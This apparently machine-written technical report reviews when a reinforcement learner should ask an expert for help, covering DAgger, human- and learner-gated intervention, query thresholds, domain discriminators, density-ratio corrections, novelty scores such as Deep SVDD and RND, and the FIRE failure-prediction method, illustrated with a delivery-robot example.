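# When a reinforcement learner should ask an expert: domain discriminators, rejection models and query thresholds

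## The decision to ask an expert

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At every step the system observes a *state*, which for a delivery robot might be its position, speed and camera image. It picks an *action*, such as turning left or stopping, and receives a *reward*, a number that records how well the step went. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to make the total reward over a run as large as possible. Papers call the system an agent, a robot or a novice; this report uses *learner* for all of them.

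A policy is dependable only in states that resemble those it was trained on, and real settings keep producing different ones. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies an example in the platform game CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the far right of the level during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the learner ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The problem had not shown up in training because running right and fetching the coin had always earned the same reward.

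An expert who can do the task, whether a person or a stronger system, could correct such mistakes, but the expert's time is expensive. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch every frame of a learner's first 4.5 hours on Atari video games and block any action that led to an outcome they had declared catastrophic. They wanted to collect enough examples to train an automatic replacement for the human. The human time required is the seconds spent per frame, times the number of frames per catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes needed to train the replacement. For the game Pong, that came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, a little over four hours. But a learner that already avoids most catastrophes attempts one only about every 100,000 frames, which raises the total to 110 days. Constant supervision therefore becomes less practical as learners improve,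 because the human must watch for longer to see each mistake. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the human could take a break and return only when the learner got close to danger or to somewhere new, which requires some way of deciding when to call the human back.

### What the expert can answer

A *query* is a single request to the expert, and the answer can take different forms. An *action label* is the action the expert would choose in the current state. A *reward label* is the expert's score for the action the learner chose. In a *takeover*, the expert controls the system for a period of time.

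Reward labels are perhaps the least obvious of these. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that sees its reward only if it asks. It aims to maximise total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus a fixed cost per query. In one example, a clinical trial, the rewards are patient outcomes, and finding one out takes an expensive medical test. The paper adds that keeping a person on call to answer without delay is also costly.

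A reward label arrives after the learner has committed to an action, so it can only improve later decisions. An action label or a takeover can also prevent an immediate mistake. Safety and learning are therefore separate reasons to ask, and a query rule that serves one may serve the other badly.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, study the first aim alone. Their learner trains without an expert and is then placed in a changed environment, where it either acts or cedes control at each step. It is scored on the reward it collects minus a penalty for the help it uses. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, study the second. In a simulated drawer-opening task, they let an expert program take over at one of six fixed moments, then retrained the learner on the same number of expert actions each time. They assumed the expert could finish the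 task from any of these moments, so the timing made little difference to the run in progress, but it greatly affected learning. Success after retraining rose from 42% when the expert took over immediately to 78% when it took over at step 80. An early takeover uses many of the expert actions to record behaviour that the policy already has.

Many systems ask an expert for both immediate help and training data. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a robot controller that passes control to an operator when its proposed movements repeatedly stop resembling successful examples. The operator's corrections then become new training data.

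### Behavioural cloning and DAgger

The simplest way to use an expert is *behavioural cloning*, which means recording the expert doing the task and training a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how the cloned policy's errors can compound as a result. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's states. One error can take the learner to a state the expert never reached, where it may keep making errors until the task ends. The chance of such an error is roughly Tε and it can affect up to T steps, so the extra cost can reach T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10, compared with 0.1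 if each error affected only its own step.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and keep the states it reaches, mistakes included.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data.
5. Retrain on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

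After some rounds, the data cover the states the learner itself reaches. If a policy errs at rate ε in the states it reaches itself, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small when mistakes are easy to undo, but it may be as large as T when a single mistake can ruin the run, and then the advantage over cloning disappears.

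Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before touching them and so never showed how to get free.

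The kart needed about 1,000 labels per round and Mario 5,000. Both experiments ran for 20 rounds, for totals of about 20,000 and 100,000 labels. Mario's expert was a planning program, but a person working at the 0.8 seconds per frame that Saunders and colleagues measured would have needed about 22 hours to label stages that an average player finds fairly easy. As the policy improves, more of the labels match the action it would have taken anyway.

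In later theory, the case for asking an expert depends on more conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can escape the penalty for long tasks if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which punishes giving the expert's action a low probability, if the total reward stays within a fixed range, and if the set of candidate policies is not too complex. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, take from the same work that interactive methods cannot beat cloning in general when labelling cost is counted in whole runs. They count it per labelled state instead. Their variant of DAgger asks about one randomly chosen state per round, and it has a better guarantee than cloning if an interactive label costs much less than R/u times as much as a recorded one, where R is the largest total reward a run can bring and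 u is the most reward a single mistake can lose. If R is 100 and u is 2, an interactive label can cost several times as much as a recorded one, as long as the ratio stays well below 50. On several of four simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat cloning with half the labels. Asking about a few states can therefore be worthwhile where mistakes are recoverable, even if the states are chosen at random.

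### Who decides when to ask

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, sorts interventions by who decides when they happen. In *human-gated* methods, a person watches and decides when to step in, while in *learner-gated* methods, which roboticists call robot-gated, the learner decides when to ask.

The standard human-gated method is HG-DAgger. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) had a driver watch a car steer itself around obstacles, take the wheel when the situation looked unsafe, and hand it back once the car was out of trouble. Only the stretches when the driver was in control became training labels. The method was intended partly to improve label quality. Under plain DAgger, the car ignores some or all of the human's steering commands, and people steer badly without feedback from the wheel. Taking over gives the driver that feedback, but the driver still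 has to monitor the car and decide when to intervene. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that bring human intervention into reinforcement learning still generally leave both tasks to the operator.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compared several methods in a driving simulator, giving each a budget of 2,000 steps of expert involvement. For the human-gated methods, every step the expert watched counted toward the budget. Cloning reached 33% success and HG-DAgger 61%. Two earlier learner-gated rules reached 60% and 58%, while the paper's own rule reached 82%, close to the expert's 84%. Letting the learner decide when to ask therefore didn't improve success by itself in this test, but using a better rule did. In a grid world of rooms and doors, all three learner-gated rules beat the human-gated methods, with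 success between 38% and 63% compared with 20% and 34%. The experts in both tests were trained neural networks, which do not get tired or distracted.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts with human supervisors. Twenty participants each supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area for three ten-minute sessions, while also checking labels on objects the robot had detected. The robot covered an average of 569 square metres with no alerts, 596 with alerts from a simple threshold rule, and 678 with alerts from a learned rule. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire were 51.5 with no alerts, 43.8 with the simple rule and 39.5 with the learned rule. The difference in area between no alerts and simple alerts is small compared with the spread between participants, so only the learned rule's gain in area is solid. The learned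 rule also interrupted less, with 10.7 alerts per session against 17.0 for the simple rule. Most participants were novices, and experienced operators may need the alerts less.

### The parts of a query rule

In a learner-gated *query rule*, the learner computes a number, called a score, from the current input and asks the expert when the score passes a threshold. The rule also specifies the response, which is what the expert does next. Rules that look unrelated can be distinguished by their score, threshold and response.

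| Rule | Score | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple alert in Jiang and colleagues | Distance moved | Under 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds | An alert; the operator decides whether to redirect the robot |
| Action-probability rule in Trinh and colleagues | Probability of the learner's favourite action | For example, the lowest 20% of values seen in training | The expert chooses one action |
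| Zhao and colleagues | Distance of the policy's internal features from those in successful demonstrations | A high percentile of the peak values on successful runs | The expert finishes the run |

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the score, which can measure either how unfamiliar an input is or how likely the learner is to handle it badly. A *domain discriminator* measures unfamiliarity. It is a classifier trained to tell new data from the *reference set*, the data the learner is taken to know. Its output reflects the density ratio, which is how much more common an input is in the new data than in the reference set. A *rejection model* learns to predict directly which inputs the learner will handle badly.

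### Performance against query rate

A stricter threshold produces fewer queries, so comparing two rules at one arbitrary threshold each shows little about which is better. Researchers usually try many thresholds, record the *query rate* (the share of decisions on which the learner asks) and the average performance at each, and plot performance against query rate. The curve runs from the learner's unaided performance at a query rate of 0% to the expert's performance at 100%. Trinh and colleagues drew such curves for CoinRun over 1,000 generated levels. If one rule performs better than another at every query rate, it is the better rule however heavily queries are penalised. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many queries are acceptable. The area under the curve reduces the comparison to one number, but it gives weight to query rates that nobody would use.

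The natural baseline, asking at random with the same probability at every step, can be hard to beat. In CoinRun, it clearly outperformed the rules based on the learner's action probabilities and roughly matched those based on detecting anomalous observations.

Danesh and colleagues instead plot returns against the penalty for each query, which they vary from near zero to the expert's average reward per step. They then take the area under the curve. This suits rules that adapt to the penalty.

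### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, 900 in familiar corridors and 100 in a mostly unfamiliar courtyard. It makes errors on 2% of the corridor decisions and 30% of the courtyard ones. The penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a query. Suppose also, for now, that the expert answers at once and is always right.

A robot that never asks makes 18 errors in the corridors and 30 in the courtyard, for a total cost of 480 that day. One that always asks makes no errors, but its queries cost 1,000. If it asks about every courtyard decision and no others, the queries cost 100 and the remaining corridor errors cost 180, for a total of 280. Each query costs 1 and reduces the expected cost of errors by 3 in the courtyard, but by only 0.2 in the corridors.

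On the curve, the robot gets 95.2% of its decisions right when it never asks. At a query rate of 10%, asking in the courtyard raises that to 98.2%. Asking at random at the same rate raises it only to about 95.7% and brings the day's cost to 532, which is higher than the cost of never asking. A perfect rule would ask only on the 48 decisions the robot would otherwise get wrong, reaching 100% at a query rate of 4.8% and a cost of 48.

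## What a domain discriminator measures

Asking the expert only in the courtyard cut the delivery robot's daily cost from 480 to 280, but this rule worked only because someone had told the robot where the courtyard was. A domain discriminator can learn to distinguish the courtyard from other places using the reference set and a sample of recent inputs, without anyone specifying what changed between them.

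### From a classifier to a density ratio

Training a discriminator takes three steps:

1. Label every input in the reference set 0 and every new input 1.
2. Choose a classifier that turns an input x into a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is new.
3. Adjust the classifier to minimise the *logistic loss*, which is −log D(x) for a new input and −log(1 − D(x)) for a reference input.

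The loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. Let p_new(x) stand for how common x is in the new data and p_ref(x) for how common it is in the reference set. If the two samples are the same size, x contributes to the average loss in proportion to

−p_new(x) log D(x) − p_ref(x) log(1 − D(x)).

The derivative with respect to D(x) is zero where p_new(x)/D(x) equals p_ref(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the output with the lowest loss:

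D(x) = p_new(x) / (p_new(x) + p_ref(x)).

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this result for a system in which one network generates artificial data and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real data. Once the generated data have the same distribution as the real data, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

Dividing D(x) by 1 − D(x) gives the density ratio p_new(x)/p_ref(x). We can therefore get the ratio from the classifier without modeling either density, which is very difficult for inputs such as camera images. Statisticians use the same equality. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) applies it to models whose likelihoods are too hard to compute directly.

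Suppose the delivery robot's reference set holds 1,000 decisions, 10 of them in the courtyard, and the new sample is the latest day's 1,000 decisions, 100 of them in the courtyard. Of the 110 courtyard decisions, 100 are new, so the classifier's best output there is 100/110, or 0.91. In the corridors, 900 of 1,890 decisions are new, so its best output is 0.48, slightly below one half because the courtyard now accounts for a larger share of the day's decisions. The density ratios are 10 for the courtyard and 0.91 for the corridors.

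### Unequal sample sizes

A robot usually has far more old data than new. If the reference set grows to 10,000 decisions with the same 1% from the courtyard, the outputs change a great deal:

| Place | New decisions | Reference decisions, small set | D | Reference decisions, large set | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Corridors | 900 | 990 | 0.48 | 9,900 | 0.08 |

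With the small reference set, a robot that asks the expert whenever D exceeds 0.5 would ask throughout the courtyard. With the large one, D is exactly 0.5 there, although neither the courtyard nor the robot has changed.

If there are n_new new inputs and n_ref reference inputs, D/(1 − D) equals the density ratio multiplied by n_new/n_ref. The correction is to multiply back:

density ratio = (n_ref/n_new) × D(x)/(1 − D(x)).

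For the large reference set, this gives 10 × 0.50/0.50 = 10 in the courtyard and 10 × 0.083/0.917 = 0.91 in the corridors, the same as before. *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives the general formula and estimates the share of new examples from the sample counts. Moving the threshold has the same effect. A threshold at a density ratio of 1 corresponds to D = 0.5 when the two samples are the same size, and to D = 1/11, or about 0.09, when there is ten times as much reference data.

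The correction works only if the classifier's probabilities reflect the imbalance. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) tested this on samples from two overlapping bell curves, with sizes ranging from 500 each to 100 and 900. A standard boosting classifier, which combines simple decision rules, overestimated the density ratio when the sample sizes were unequal. The test used a small number of rules to isolate the problem, so a fully trained classifier may be less biased.

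### Origins in active learning

The idea of sending unfamiliar examples to an expert comes from *active learning*, in which a model helps choose the examples that people should label. Usually there is a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool, and the aim is to gain as much accuracy as possible from a fixed number of labels. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) classes methods that look for examples unlike the labelled ones as "discriminative", and traces the use of a classifier for this purpose in a new domain back to 2010.

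That early method, ALDA, was already close to a query rule. *Active Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Su, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) describes how ALDA first picks an example from the new domain, then uses a "domain separator" to determine whether the label comes from an existing classifier, at no cost, or from the expert.

*Discriminative Active Learning* (Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) applied the idea to neural networks. The method first trains a network on the labelled images and uses its internal features as a compact description of every image. A second, small network then learns from those features to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones, and people label the K images that it most confidently classifies as unlabelled. The process repeats until the labelling budget runs out. The labelled set serves as the reference set, and the method adds examples where that set has few relative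 to the pool.

A large network can memorise which images belong to which set. Every pool image would then score close to 1, including those that closely resemble labelled ones. To prevent this, Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz stopped training early, at 98% accuracy when the pool was ten times the size of the labelled set. At that ratio, a classifier that always predicts "unlabelled" is already right 91% of the time.

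They compared the method with five others and with random choice on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), averaging over 20 runs. When people labelled 10 or 100 images at a time, the methods that chose images the classifier was uncertain about did best. With batches in the thousands, nearly all the methods performed alike and beat random choice. The discriminator's ranking of the MNIST images was uncorrelated with the uncertainty rankings, so it was measuring something different, even though it led to similar accuracy.

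The paper's theoretical motivation is a known upper bound on the error of a classifier trained on one data set and used on another. The bound includes a measure of how well the best classifier of a given type can separate the two sets. This measure is twice the largest difference between the share of one set that such a classifier flags and the share of the other, so it runs from 0 to 2. In the robot example, the best classifier flags the courtyard, which makes up 10% of the new data and 1% of the reference set, so the measure is 0.18. A small value is reassuring, but because the bound is only an upper limit, a large value does not show that the learner will fail. The bound also applies to the average error over all the new data, while a query rule has to decide about one input at a time.

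In active learning, Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz could rank the whole pool and take the top K. Correcting for sample size doesn't change that ranking, because it multiplies every density ratio by the same factor. A robot that must decide whether to ask before its next action has no pool to rank, so it needs an absolute threshold, and the correction can change whether it asks.

### Combining the ratio with uncertainty

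Su and colleagues addressed a related problem. They had many labelled images from a *source* domain and wanted a classifier for a *target* domain where labels were scarce. Their score multiplies two quantities:

score(x) = D(x)/(1 − D(x)) × H(x).

The first is the density ratio, which they call the importance weight. (They label the source 1 and the target 0, so the fraction in their formula is inverted.) H(x) is the *entropy* of the classifier's prediction, which is zero when the classifier gives one class all the probability and highest when it spreads the probability evenly.

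The product comes from a method for training a model on one domain to perform well on another. The method weights each example's loss by the density ratio. Computing the loss requires a label, so the product uses entropy for unlabelled images. Entropy is the average loss the classifier would have if its predicted probabilities were correct, so confident mistakes get low scores. For example, an image with a density ratio of 10 and a prediction split 99 to 1 between two classes scores 0.56, while an image with a ratio of 4 and an even split scores 2.8. The first image ranks far lower even if the classifier is wrong about it. The CoinRun learner made this kind of confident mistake when it ran past the coin.

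The discriminator in this system also helps to train the classifier. Both read the same features, and *adversarial training* adjusts those features to help the classifier recognise objects and to make the two domains harder for the discriminator to tell apart. This pushes the domains closer together in feature space, so that what the classifier learned from the source carries over to the target.

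In the main experiment, the source was a set of 73,257 colour images of digits and the target was MNIST. People labelled 10 images per round, chosen by the score. The system reached 95% accuracy with 160 labels, while random choice needed about twice as many. The density ratio alone beat entropy alone, and their product beat both. Results were more mixed in other tests. On office objects, a pure uncertainty score did slightly better than the combined score, with an average accuracy of 81.3% against 80.7%. In detecting cars in street scenes, the combined score reached an average precision of 60.4% with 100 labelled images, compared with 58.6% for random choice. With 200 images, the figures were 62.3% and 61.7%.

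Su and colleagues also tried the score without adversarial training, and on the digits it did worse than choosing images at random. They attributed this to the discriminator separating the domains too easily and so picking images with too little variety.

### When the two sets do not overlap

The formula for D explains that failure. If the reference set contains no courtyard decisions, p_ref is zero there, D is 1 and the density ratio is infinite. Suppose the robot also makes five visits that day to a loading bay that is missing from the reference set too. D is 1 in both places, even though the courtyard is twenty times more common. The discriminator still identifies both as new, but it can no longer rank them.

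An output of 1 is enough for the rule if the expert has time for every new input. If the expert can handle only a few, the rule needs another way to choose among them. The true ratio is infinite for all of them, so any small differences between their outputs mostly reflect when training stopped and how flexible the classifier is.

A flexible classifier can produce the same result by memorising each image, even when both samples come from the same corridor, because two camera images are almost never identical. Testing the discriminator on inputs it did not see in training reveals this memorisation. If it separates the training inputs perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones, it has found no real difference between the samples.

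Avoiding the raw ratio can limit the damage. *Importance Weighted Adversarial Nets for Partial Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) transfers a classifier to a target domain that contains only some of the source's classes. It weights each source image by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image came from the target, which reduces the influence of source images unlike anything in the target. The weight stays between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so a few extreme images cannot dominate.

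### Features that hide the domain

A discriminator that takes a network's features as input measures the density ratio of those features, which may omit what makes an input new. In the extreme case, a network might give the courtyard and the corridors identical features. The discriminator then could not distinguish the 1,000 new decisions from the 1,000 reference ones, and its best output would be 0.5 for every decision.

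Adversarial training ideally produces features from which no classifier can recover the domain, so a discriminator applied to them has nothing left to detect. Su and colleagues' method worked with features that overlapped enough to prevent saturation but still carried some information about the domain. Zhang, Ding and colleagues used one discriminator to compute the weights and another to align the features. The first had no direct influence on the features, but its inputs still changed as the second helped to align them. A query rule is safer if its discriminator uses features from a network that was not trained adversarially.

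Ordinary training can also discard information about the domain. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers trained on images of a single kind, such as medical scans. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to identify the disease if every training image is an X-ray. They proved that if a network keeps only the information it needs for its task, and the domain is independent of the features that determine the class, the network's features carry no information about the domain. Real networks discard less information than this, but the effect still appears. A detector based on a medical classifier had a 53% false-positive rate, at a 95% true-positive rate, when distinguishing medical images from handwritten digits.

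Pretraining on varied images did not help much if further training then specialised the network. One such network averaged a 38.9% error rate on images from other domains. When Yang and colleagues left a general-purpose network unchanged and measured the distance from each image to its neighbours in the training set, the rate fell to 0.9%. But that detector had a 79.7% error rate on unfamiliar classes within the same domain. They therefore proposed two stages. The first uses the general features to reject any image further from its neighbours than 99% of the training images are, and the second uses the specialised features to look for unfamiliar classes.

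These results complicate the case for using the task network's features, although Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz found that their method performed much worse on raw images. Task features make the discriminator sensitive to differences that matter for the task, but they may hide a change of setting. Encoding that it is indoors does little to help a robot trained only in corridors, so its features may be a poor basis for detecting the courtyard. The evidence comes from image classifiers, and it is less clear how strongly policies trained by reinforcement learning show the same effect.

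### Scores that need only familiar data

A discriminator needs examples of the new domain, and the robot has none on its first trip outdoors. The formula for D is undefined for an input absent from both sets, because it becomes zero divided by zero, so a discriminator trained on corridors and courtyards could output anything in a loading bay. In safety work, examples of the new domain are normally unavailable. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) defines the detection task as building a detector from training data alone and then using it in an unknown environment.

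*One-class* scores fit this case because they describe the reference set and measure how far an input departs from it. One widely used example is Deep SVDD, short for Deep Support Vector Data Description, from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*. A network φ maps each input to a point, and training pulls the points for all n reference inputs towards a fixed centre c by minimising

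(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² + a penalty on large network weights.

The score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². To map varied inputs close to one point, the network has to extract the features they share, so an input that lacks those features should be mapped further from the centre.

The objective also has a useless solution, in which the network maps every input to c and every score is zero. Ruff and colleagues call this *hypersphere collapse*. They showed that it can occur if training can move the centre, or if the network has bias terms, which are constants added inside a layer that let the network produce the same output for every input. They therefore removed the bias terms and fixed the centre at the average output of the untrained network. Trinh and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on what their CoinRun learner saw during ordinary play. This was the anomaly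 rule that did roughly as well as asking at random.

*Random network distillation*, or RND, measures novelty through prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it to reward game-playing learners for reaching new places. It uses two networks:

1. The *target* network gets random weights that never change, so it turns each input x into a fixed but arbitrary list of numbers f(x).
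2. The *predictor* network learns to reproduce those numbers on the reference inputs.
3. The score of an input is the squared difference between the two outputs.

The target's outputs have no meaning, but the predictor is trained to match them only on familiar inputs, so it tends to be wrong on unfamiliar ones. In a test on MNIST, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant. The error on unseen images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the mixture grew. In principle, a predictor could learn to match the target on every input, which would remove the signal, but this did not happen with standard training.

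The random target always gives the same output for the same input, which removes a source of error that affects more natural targets, such as the next video frame. If a screen in the game shows random static, nobody can predict the next frame, so the error stays high however often the learner has seen the screen.

For a long time it was unclear what the RND error measured. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks of matching design, the error's expected value equals the variance of a deep ensemble. A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, and its variance is how much their predictions disagree. RND therefore estimates that disagreement while training only one network. Real networks have finite width,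 so for them the equality is only approximate.

These scores differ from a discriminator's output in three ways. They are available before the first new input arrives. They reflect how far an input is from the reference set, but not how common it is in the new setting, so a single odd camera frame can score as high as a place the robot will visit every day. They also lack a natural scale. A density ratio of 10 means the same on any robot, whereas *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the RND error as an unnormalised distance that does not fall at a well-defined rate as visits accumulate. Burda and colleagues found that the size of the error varied greatly between games and over time. A designer therefore has to set the threshold from the scores on familiar data, as RND-DAgger does when it uses the error to decide when to call an expert.

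Both kinds of score can miss a change if they are computed from one observation at a time. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish *sensory* anomalies, such as a smudge on the camera lens, from *semantic* ones, which change how the environment responds, such as altered gravity. On a wet corridor floor, every camera image might look familiar while the robot's brakes work less well. Nasvytis and colleagues also found that leading detectors missed disturbances that were correlated over time, and proposed a detector that computes hundreds of statistics over a window of recent observations. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with two, the window's average and the similarity of its last value to the earlier ones. This cut computation about 600-fold and raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average. A discriminator can use the same remedy by taking a short history,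 including the robot's actions, as each input.

### After the new inputs join the reference set

Designers often add new inputs to the reference set as they arrive. Suppose the delivery robot starts with 1,000 reference decisions, 10 of them in the courtyard, and adds each day's 1,000 decisions before comparing the set with the following day. After one addition, 110 of the 2,000 reference decisions come from the courtyard, or 5.5%. The courtyard still makes up 10% of new data, so the density ratio falls from 10 to 1.8, and D, corrected for sample size, falls from 0.91 to 0.65. After nine additions, D is 0.52. If each day's data replaced the reference set instead, D would fall to 0.5 on the second day.

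This calculation does not depend on how well the robot drives. Even if the robot has learned nothing from its visits, asking in the courtyard still saves 200 a day. But a rule that asks when the density ratio exceeds 5 would stop asking after the first addition.

Discriminative Active Learning deliberately uses this property. To avoid choosing many near-identical images in one batch, Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz split the batch into 10 to 20 smaller ones. After choosing each smaller batch, they move its images into the labelled set and retrain the discriminator before anyone has supplied a label. Similar images then score lower, although the classifier has learned nothing about any of them. RND behaves the same way. Zanger and colleagues' formula for the variance includes the training inputs but not their labels, so correct and incorrect labels would give the same score.

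Freezing the reference set causes the opposite problem. If it always consists of the original 1,000 decisions, D stays at 0.91 in the courtyard even after the robot has become as reliable there as in the corridors. Queries in the courtyard would then no longer be worthwhile.

A designer could add an input to the old data only after the learner has shown that it can handle similar ones, or could choose different data to compare. FIRE, a system that halts a robot when it predicts a failure, trains its discriminator on expert and non-expert behaviour instead of old and new data. Both approaches add information about performance that a comparison of old and new inputs lacks.

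## Discriminators that call the expert during learning

A discriminator that compares a learner's behaviour with an expert's takes the expert's steps as the reference set and the learner's steps as the "new" data. Each step is a state paired with an action. A high output means that a step looks more like the learner's than the expert's.

### Adversarial imitation learning

Discriminators of this kind come from *adversarial imitation learning*, in which a learner tries to behave so much like an expert that a classifier cannot tell them apart. The best-known version is GAIL, short for Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes one round of training:

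1. Run the policy and use the current discriminator to score its steps.
2. Use reinforcement learning to change the policy so that its steps look more expert-like to the discriminator.
3. Hold the policy fixed and retrain the discriminator on the expert's recordings and the updated policy's steps.

The discriminator therefore replaces a hand-written reward. The reward in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) is −log D, if we reverse the paper's scale so that a high D means "learner". A step with D = 0.9 gets a reward of about 0.1, one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.7, and one with D = 0.1 gets about 2.3.

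Outputs near 0.5 do not prove that the learner has caught up, even though perfect imitation would bring every output to 0.5. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) used GAIL to train a learner on a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goals. The learner played badly and mostly drifted towards the centre of the board, although the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time. To find out what the discriminator had learned, they took expert steps, varied only the distance between peg and ball, and recomputed the output. It rose steadily with distance, which makes sense if experts stay near the ball, but only from 0.48 to 0.50. A rule that calls the expert when the output exceeds 0.5 would not have done so in this test, however far the peg was from the ball. Sohm and colleagues caution that the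 learner moved at up to 1.0 metres per second and the expert at no more than 0.2. The discriminator may have separated them by speed alone, so its weak response to distance may not have caused the poor play.

### FIRE

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, turned an expert-versus-learner discriminator into a query rule. FIRE stands for Failure Identification to Reduce Expert burden. Unlike GAIL, it doesn't use the discriminator as a reward. The policy learns by behavioural cloning, and the discriminator only decides when to stop the robot and request a takeover. The procedure is as follows:

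1. Record 15 or 50 demonstrations, depending on the task, and clone a first policy from them.
2. Let that policy run for about 125 episodes, or 15 minutes, to collect examples of the learner's behaviour.
3. Train the discriminator on the expert's and the learner's steps, and continue training it after every episode.
4. At each step, compute D for the current state and the policy's action. If D has been above 0.5 for β steps in a row, stop the robot and ask a person whether it is about to fail.
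5. If the person says yes, they steer the robot to a state from which they think the policy can finish the task. Their steps join the expert data, and the policy trains on them.
6. If the person says no, the robot carries on.

In the paper, a high output means "expert", so its D is one minus the D used here, and its rule requires β outputs below 0.5.

Requiring a run of high outputs protects against noise. β starts at 20 steps, or two seconds. Steps a tenth of a second apart are far from independent, so runs of 20 high outputs are much more common than the roughly one in a million expected from independent coin flips.

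β also changes with the person's answers. A correct prediction leaves it alone. A false alarm raises it by 1, which makes the rule slower to stop the robot. If the person has to step in because the rule missed a failure, β falls by 3. Ablett and colleagues chose the larger change for missed failures because these either ruin the attempt or demand a fast reaction, whereas after a false alarm the person only has to let the robot continue. With these settings, β stops drifting when there are three false alarms for every missed failure.

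This adjustment requires someone to notice the missed failures. A person who looks up only when called will see false alarms but no misses, so β can only rise and the robot will call less and less often. FIRE therefore doesn't completely free the expert from watching. It could lower β whenever an episode ends in failure without an alarm, since it already receives a success or failure signal at the end of each episode. Stopping to ask also limits the method to slow tasks that a robot can safely interrupt.

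### How well FIRE worked

Ablett and colleagues tested FIRE with a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing one block up to another, placing a cylinder on a coaster, and picking up a long block at any angle and putting it on a plate. FIRE's success rate exceeded 80% on all three within 50 minutes of execution. Cloning did substantially worse when trained on the same amount of expert data, given as complete demonstrations. An adversarial imitation method designed to need little practice struggled with pushing and failed at placing the cylinder.

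These comparisons suggest that a policy learns more from corrections than from extra demonstrations. They don't show how much the discriminator contributed, because the corrections might have been just as useful if a person had chosen when to step in or had stepped in at random moments.

In a second experiment, Ablett and colleagues tested the predictions directly. They saved the policy at several stages of training, ran it for 200 episodes without interruption, and checked which failures the rule would have predicted at different values of β. For comparison, they trained an ensemble of ten policies on the same expert data and counted strong disagreement between their actions as a predicted failure. FIRE did better than chance in most cases, but neither method was always best. Predicting a failure whenever either method did was never much worse than using FIRE alone, and it still worked reasonably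 well where the ensemble was better. FIRE's predictions did not consistently improve as training went on.

The predictions could also come late. From the average outputs in successful and failed episodes, Ablett and colleagues estimated how large β had to be for the rule to be right more often than not:

| Task | Episode length | Smallest useful β | Earliest possible alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 70 steps | 30 | 43% of the way through |
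| Placing a cylinder | 70 steps | 35 | 50% |
| Placing a long block | 80 steps | 50 | 63% |

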